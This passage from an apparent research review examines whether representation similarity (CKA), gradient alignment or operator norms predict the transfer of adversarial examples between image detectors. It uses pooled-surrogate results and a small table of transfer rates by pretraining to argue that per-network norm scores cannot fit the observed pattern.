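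Averages over surrogates also hide how vulnerable a target is. For every image, Mamede and colleagues checked whether any example from a pool of surrogates fooled the target. The success rate was 64.5% even after they excluded surrogates that shared the target's design or were trained on all of its manipulated training images. This is an upper bound, because an attacker without feedback from the target would not know which example to use. But it means a low CKA with one surrogate, or a failed attack from it, is poor evidence that a network is safe.

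Mamede and colleagues suggest that shared designs and shared data may align networks in different ways, but they did not measure gradients or representations. None of these studies tests whether a similarity score improves predictions once design, pretraining and training data are known. The correlation within language-model families comes closest to such a test, but models in one family can still differ in how much training data they share. On present evidence, how two networks were built is a better-tested basis for predicting transfer than their CKA alone.

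### Similarity compared with norms

None of these studies measured operator norms, so there is no direct comparison between norms and representation similarity. The detector results still show a limit on what norms can predict. Because a norm belongs to one network, a predictor built from norms would naturally give each surrogate a score for how well its examples transfer and each target a score for how easily it is fooled, then add the two scores. The table shows the average success of the attack with random transformations, in per cent, for detectors with the same or different pretraining.

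| Pretraining of the two detectors | Average transfer |
|---|---|
| Both face recognition | 33 |
| Both ImageNet | 27 |
| Different, in the two directions | 6 and 12 |

If the surrogate and target scores are added, the two matched averages must have the same total as the two mismatched ones, because each total contains every surrogate score and every target score once. The actual totals are 60 and 18, so even the best choice of scores would miss each of the four averages by 10.5 points. Multiplying the scores also fails, because the product of the two matched averages would have to equal the product of the two mismatched ones, and these products are 891 and 72.

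A predictor could avoid this limit by comparing the two networks' norms and predicting more transfer when the norms are close. That might work if each kind of pretraining left a recognisable pattern of norms, but the norms would then identify the training history rather than measure amplification.

Norms may be more useful for predicting differences between targets, which were large in several of these studies. Gradient alignment, by contrast, describes a pair of networks, and it predicted transfer well in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. Mamede and colleagues have released the full table of pairwise results for the 60 detectors, which could be used to compare the candidate predictors. Adding CKA, a calibrated neighbour score, gradient alignment and layer norms to that table would show how much each explains beyond shared design and shared training.
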